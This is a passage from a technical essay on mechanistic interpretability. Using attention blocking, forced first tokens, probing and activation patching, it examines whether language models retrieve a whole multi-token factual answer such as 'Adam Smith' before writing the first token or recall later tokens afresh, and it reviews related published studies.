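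This preference for recent tokens doesn't by itself distinguish string completion from early retrieval. In "Answer: Adam", the colon is one token before " Adam", so attention to it is short-range in both cases. The layer where the attention occurs is more informative, because attention to the colon in the first few layers can hardly bring back a retrieved surname, but attention in late layers could.

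### The relay problem

Information about the book can still reach " Adam" indirectly when " Adam" is blocked from attending to the title. The question mark, "Answer" and the colon all come after the title, so they can attend to it, and " Adam" can attend to them. The colon almost certainly holds some information about the book, because the model needed it there to predict " Adam". If the direct block has no effect, the result is therefore compatible with all three cases.

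*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) shows how much a relay can matter. In its task, the model reads a text describing which object is in which box, then answers a question such as which box the medicine is in. Blocking the final position from reading "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking it from reading the token after "medicine" cut accuracy to 8%, so much of the accuracy left after the first block had depended on a copy of the information one position later.

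*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Each image is a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and a typical question asks for the letter inside the star. The researchers found 32 heads that read this letter from the image at the final colon. When they blocked those heads from reading the image, 88.2% of the answers survived, because positions between the shape's name and the colon had also read the letter. Only 2.6% survived when they blocked both routes, so the first result alone would have made the 32 heads look much less important than they were.

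For " Smith", researchers can test the routes separately and together. The next table shows how D is expected to change when they block attention from different positions to the title in every layer. "Between" means the positions after the title and before " Adam".

| Positions that cannot read the title | String completion | Further recall, directly from the title | Further recall, through a relay | Early retrieval |
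|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Adam" only | No effect | Large | Little | Little |
| Between only | No effect | Little | Large | Large |
| " Adam" and between | No effect | Large | Large | Large |

If either route alone is enough, only the bottom row shows a large effect, so blocking both routes is the safest test of whether the model needs the title at all.

The last two columns are identical. In both cases " Adam" depends on a position in between, such as the colon. Under early retrieval, the colon holds the surname. Under relayed further recall, it holds information about the book, which the model uses to work out the surname at " Adam".

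Attribution can help distinguish these cases. If the colon already holds the surname in a form the output can use, attention to the colon should directly raise the score for " Smith". If it instead holds information about the book, most of the increase should come from MLPs at " Adam". However, Yan and Jia caution that it is hard to tell whether an MLP retrieves an answer or amplifies one already in the state.

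### The Adam Smith test, step by step

The full test combines these measurements. The results below are invented and continue the earlier example:

1. Choose two questions of equal length and check that the model answers "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" without help.
2. Supply " Adam" in both and record D, which is 5 for *The Wealth of Nations* and −3 for Maroon 5.
3. Split D by component. The embedding and early MLPs contribute 2 points in both runs, so the string alone favours " Smith". The first question adds 3 points and the second takes away 5.
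4. Block " Adam" from reading *The Wealth of Nations*. D falls from 5 to 4.5.
5. Remove that block and stop the positions in between from reading the title instead. D falls to 2.4.
6. Apply both blocks. D falls to 2, which is what the string alone contributes.
7. Remove the blocks and copy the colon's states from the Maroon 5 run, in all layers. D falls from 5 to −2, which is 7/8 of the way to −3.

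Steps 5 and 6 show that the model needs the title to write " Smith", although step 4 alone would suggest that it hardly does. They also show that most of the information arrives through the positions in between, and step 7 shows that the colon is the main one. Neither string completion nor further recall directly from the title can explain these results. That leaves early retrieval and further recall through the colon. Further recall would be somewhat more likely because MLPs contribute most of the difference between the questions, though Yan and Jia's caveat about amplification applies.

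A researcher who recorded only the model's output would have missed the effect of the blocks, because even with D at 2, " Smith" is about seven times as probable as " Levine" and the model would probably write the same answer. The Maroon 5 question is a more sensitive test because blocking both routes from the band's name would raise D from −3 to about 2 and change the answer from " Levine" to " Smith". It is therefore better to include answers that are not the most common continuation of their first token.

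As in the behavioural test, the questions about Keynes and Mill would make a stricter pair. " John" would be supplied as the first answer token for both, and D would be the score for " Maynard" minus the score for " Stuart".

One pair of questions is also too few to identify the important heads. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on 200 pairs, used another 100 to decide how many heads to include, and reported results on 500 new pairs. They compared each set of heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. These precautions matter because a search over more than a thousand heads will find some that seem important by chance.

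### Evidence from lists of answers

The closest evidence from text models comes from questions with several answers. Yan and Jia asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B chat models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only lists where all three answers were correct.

Before each answer, attention in the middle layers carried information about the subject to the final position. Its output favoured the subject's name far more than any answer. MLPs in the middle and later layers then raised the scores of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention and MLPs lowered the scores of the earlier answers again.

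To test whether the MLPs used the subject, Yan and Jia blocked the final position from attending to the subject and recorded how the MLP outputs changed. Blocking it made the MLPs promote the answers less, including the second and third. This resembles further recall, because the model uses the subject again after it has begun to answer. But blocking attention to earlier answers also reduced support for new ones. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may reuse work it did for the earlier answers, which would be closer to early retrieval.

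However, a second song is a new answer, while " Smith" continues an answer the model has already begun. For Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You", Yan and Jia examine the prediction of "Shape" but skip " of" and " You". The model might return to the subject at the start of each title and then complete the title as a string.

Gandikota and colleagues also asked the model to list the letter in every panel with a given shape. When they blocked the comma after an answer from attending to that answer, the model repeated the letter 67.8% of the time. Blocking the comma from attending to the colon, where the model had predicted the first letter, left 99.8% of the answers unchanged. The model seems to work out the next answer from the image and what it has already written, rather than from a list stored at the colon. The relay problem applies here too, since the letters in between could have passed on information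 from the colon.

These answers are single letters that the model reads from an image, so they have no later tokens and don't require the model to recall facts. The study is more useful here for its method than as evidence about " Smith".

### Later tokens of the same answer

No published study seems to directly compare what attention and MLPs contribute to the first and later tokens of the same factual answers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* notes that almost all research on how language models work internally uses tasks with a single output token. The studies of factual recall in this section mostly fit that description. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* keeps only one-token answers, and Fierro and colleagues examine only the first answer token. The roughly 50,000 trivia prompts that Shilov and colleagues added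 to their data all end just before the first answer token.

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, come closest to a direct comparison. They switched off the MLPs in a window of layers while the model predicted each token of a correct answer, and measured how much the log-probability of that token fell:

$$\Delta(w) = \log P(a) - \log P_{w\ \text{off}}(a)$$

The largest drop came from layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, and from layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. This fits the prediction that middle and late MLPs matter for recall. But Ryu and colleagues averaged the drops over all the tokens in a multi-token answer. A drop of 3 for " Adam" and 0 for " Smith" gives the same average as 1.5 for each, but only the first pattern would suggest string completion. Separate results for each position would resolve much of the question about MLPs.

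Attention could be compared in a similar way. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and measured how strongly the model attended to a person's name when it predicted the first token of a fact about that person. This attention grew over a long period in which the model's predictions barely improved, just before it began to learn individual facts.

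Zucchet and colleagues chose the first token because it is the main position that tests recall. Their biographies also contain full birth dates, such as March 16, 2042. If the parts of each date are independent, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, then under further recall the model would also attend strongly to the name when predicting the day and year, unless the information arrives through a relay. Under early retrieval, it would instead attend to the position just before the month.

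## Whether the rest of the answer is already present when the first token is written

Under early retrieval, a model that regularly writes " Smith" after " Adam" would identify Adam Smith at the colon, and this one retrieved answer would produce both tokens. The first token would then predict the second without causing it.

Across many questions, " Smith" follows " Adam" and " Ricardo" follows " David". A common cause, such as the model's state at the colon, would explain this pattern as well as a direct effect of the first token on the second. Within a single question, that state is the same whichever token follows the colon, so if replacing " Adam" with " David" makes " Ricardo" more likely, the change of token caused the increase. This holds whether the model sampled " David" or a researcher supplied it, because the next step receives the same input.

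### Forcing a different first token

This suggests a simple test. Take a question that the model answers correctly, supply a different first token, and let the model continue. If the question is about *The Wealth of Nations* and the forced token is " David", there are three main outcomes:

- The remainder persists, giving "David Smith". The model can produce the surname without " Adam".
- The remainder changes, for example to "David Ricardo". The first token has a strong effect.
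- The model repairs the answer, as in "David Hume's friend Adam Smith". The token changes the next few words but not the author that the model finally names.

Persistence and repair could each result from early retrieval or from further recall, in which the model looks up the author again after " David". A change is also ambiguous, since " Smith" might still be present in the state at the colon but get a lower probability than " Ricardo" because the model has no record of an economist called David Smith.

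Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than looking only at the output. Let q be the question about *The Wealth of Nations* and q′ the one about Keynes's *General Theory*. The persistence of " Smith", in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{Smith} \mid q, \text{David})}{P(\text{Smith} \mid q', \text{David})}$$

The question about Keynes controls for how common the name David Smith is. If the two probabilities are 4% and 0.5%, the persistence is 3 bits, which is a clear trace of the original answer even if the model writes " Ricardo".

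The closest published results come from Sok and colleagues, who supplied incorrect starts to the model's answers. These starts changed most answers, usually to something of the right type, but mostly on questions the model had also answered wrongly without them. On those questions, the model's states may not have contained a correct answer that could persist.

### Reading later tokens from one state

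If the model retrieves the whole answer early, the later tokens should be readable from the hidden state at the colon. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea on ordinary text with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The researchers took 1,000 positions where the model predicted the next token correctly, and used the hidden state at each to predict that token and the three after it. For example, in "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at " in" leads the model to write " New", and they tested whether that state also contains " York".

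They compared four methods. One linear map converts the state directly into token scores, and another predicts the model's final state at a later position. The other two methods copy the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt and let the model run from there. The prompt is either a fixed phrase, such as a request to hear more about something, or ten vectors trained for the purpose. These are the best accuracies in *Future Lens*, where a correct prediction is one that matches the model's own output:

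| Method | Next token | One further | Two further | Three further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

For the token after next, bigram predictions reached 20.1%.

The trained prompt reaches 48.4% using more than a single copied state, because both prompt methods also supply the tokens in between. The model therefore sees " New" when it predicts " York". These tokens probably account for much of the accuracy. With the fixed prompt, accuracy rises with distance, although one would expect a state to contain less about more distant tokens. The linear maps use only the state, and their accuracy falls with distance. Running the same prompts without the copied state would show how much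 the state adds.

On names of several tokens, the trained prompt predicted the three later tokens with 44%, 42% and 37% accuracy, slightly below its results on all text. For the token after next, its accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence in the next token was at least 90%, and 26% when that confidence was below 30%. The later tokens of well-known facts may therefore be easier to predict than the averages suggest.

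### Preparation or by-product

Even if the colon's state contains " Smith", the model may not have computed it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help with later predictions, even though they don't help with the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

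Early retrieval of "Adam Smith" could easily be breadcrumbs, since identifying the author is probably the best way to predict " Adam". In the birth dates that Allen-Zhu and Li invented, by contrast, the year doesn't help to predict the month, so a model that had the year ready before writing the month would be pre-caching. Their models had trouble giving the year alone, which suggests that they weren't pre-caching it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs more layers because the model must anticipate the rest, which would also be pre-caching.

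Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching, because an error at a later token also changes how the model computes earlier states. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, the training signal is

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Wu and colleagues removed the terms where j is greater than i. A model trained in this "myopic" way can still read its earlier states, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later positions. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

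They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and must output either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. Computing sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help with the current output, but it makes the later sum much easier. When the sum was the target 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer model had a loss of 0.003 and a myopic one had a loss of 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to pre-cache when it helps with the task.

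On ordinary text, myopic training did only slightly worse than standard training. A model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 with standard training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict only the present token using earlier states from the standard model. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens makes the standard model only very slightly worse at predicting the present one.

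The myopia gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so pre-caching may matter more in today's much larger models, although these runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary training. The reported gaps are also averages over all tokens, and the later tokens of names make up only a small part of ordinary text. Measuring the gap on those tokens alone would give better evidence about " Smith".

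### How far ahead, and how many answers

How far ahead a model computes seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied this in models about the size of the smallest GPT-3. They trained a network to compress groups of states into a limited set of codes. One code, Z_pre, summarises the states at all the prompt positions in every layer but the last. Another, Z_τ, summarises the final-layer state from which the model predicts the token τ places after the next one. By counting which codes occur together, they estimated the mutual information between the two and divided it by the highest value at any of the positions they compared:

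$$\text{nMI}(\tau) = \frac{I(Z_{\text{pre}};\, Z_{\tau})}{\max_n I(Z_{\text{pre}};\, Z_n)}$$

In sentences from an artificial grammar, this measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, where the prompt lists the connections of a graph, it stayed high along the whole path. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's states contained more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

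They also tested whether the model represents answers it doesn't give. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no nodes in common. When a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction wrote one correct path, its prompt states contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. For a model trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8.

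This complicates the forced-token test. If the model's state at the colon contains both Adam Smith and David Ricardo, forcing " David" could select the other answer, so a changed remainder would not mean that the model retrieved anything new. But finding a path through a graph in the prompt is quite different from recalling a fact. The measure also covers all the prompt positions together, so a high value for a later token could mean either that its answer is ready at the last position or that the model will work it out later from earlier positions.

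### Answers that affect the word before them

Two studies from 2026 come closer to short factual answers, and they change the model's states instead of only reading them. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) asked 23 open models questions whose answer was a noun such as "eye" or "heart". For each pair of nouns, they averaged the model's state at the question mark over 13 questions per noun. They then multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added it to the state at the question mark in a new question. This shifted the answer towards the other noun, and in all the models it also shifted the article before the noun between "an" and "a".

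If the article counts as part of the answer, the first token here depends on a later one, which is the reverse of the usual account. The model writes "an" because it has already selected "eye". However, questions about eyes also tend to produce "an", so the averaged difference may make "an" more likely directly rather than through "eye".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested that possibility in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They split the MLP outputs into features that each stand for roughly one concept. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were already active. Switching such features off made the correct "an" less likely. The effects were much weaker when they changed these features but froze all the others, so most of the influence on the article passed through other features. Only the largest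 of these models chose "an" reliably.

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". The objection likely does apply to factual answers, though. The model may well treat "Adam Smith" as one long word and might then retrieve it whole.

A single state can hold enough information to reproduce a whole name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), Phi-2 regenerated 93% of names exactly from the state at the name's last token, when the name had appeared in context. But the model had just read those names, whereas at the colon it has not yet written any of the answer.

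### From readable to used

A probe can predict a later token from a state that no later step uses. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found this in rhyming couplets, where the first line might end in "fright" and the second in "night". The line break separates the rhyme word from the second line, much as the colon separates the book's title from the answer. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models tested, a linear probe on the state at the line break could often predict the second line's last word.

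When the state at the line break was replaced with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B's second line took the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where replacing the state at the rhyme word worked well. Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but took the rhyme from the original rhyme word.

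For a fact, the equivalent would be recalling the author a second time. " Smith" would be readable at the colon, but the model would still go back to "Nations" at the " Adam" position. The comparison is loose, because finding a rhyme again from a word is probably easier than recalling an author again from a title.

Interventions at the end of the prompt can already change the first answer token. *Relation Before Entity* copied the last position's state in late layers from one prompt into another, and the model gave the first prompt's answer in 88% to 97% of cases. A similar test for the second token could reuse the questions about Keynes and Mill, with " John" supplied as the first answer token for both.

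Copying the whole state would bring back the relay problem, because it would also copy information about the other question. Averaging over questions, as Maar and colleagues did, reduces it. The answer to one set of questions would be Keynes, such as who wrote *The General Theory* and who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods. The answer to the other set would be Mill, such as who wrote *On Liberty* and which philosopher sat in Parliament for Westminster in the 1860s. The difference between the two sets' average late-layer states at the colon should mostly reflect the two men rather than any particular question.

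If adding this difference to a question about Keynes turns " Maynard" into " Stuart", later steps can use an answer that the model retrieved before the first token. Showing that they normally do requires removing that direction from the colon's state and checking whether " Maynard" becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the model may be recalling " Maynard" again from the question or reading a copy at another position. If the model still produces " Smith" after a forced " David", removing the equivalent direction for Smith would show whether " Smith" comes from the colon.
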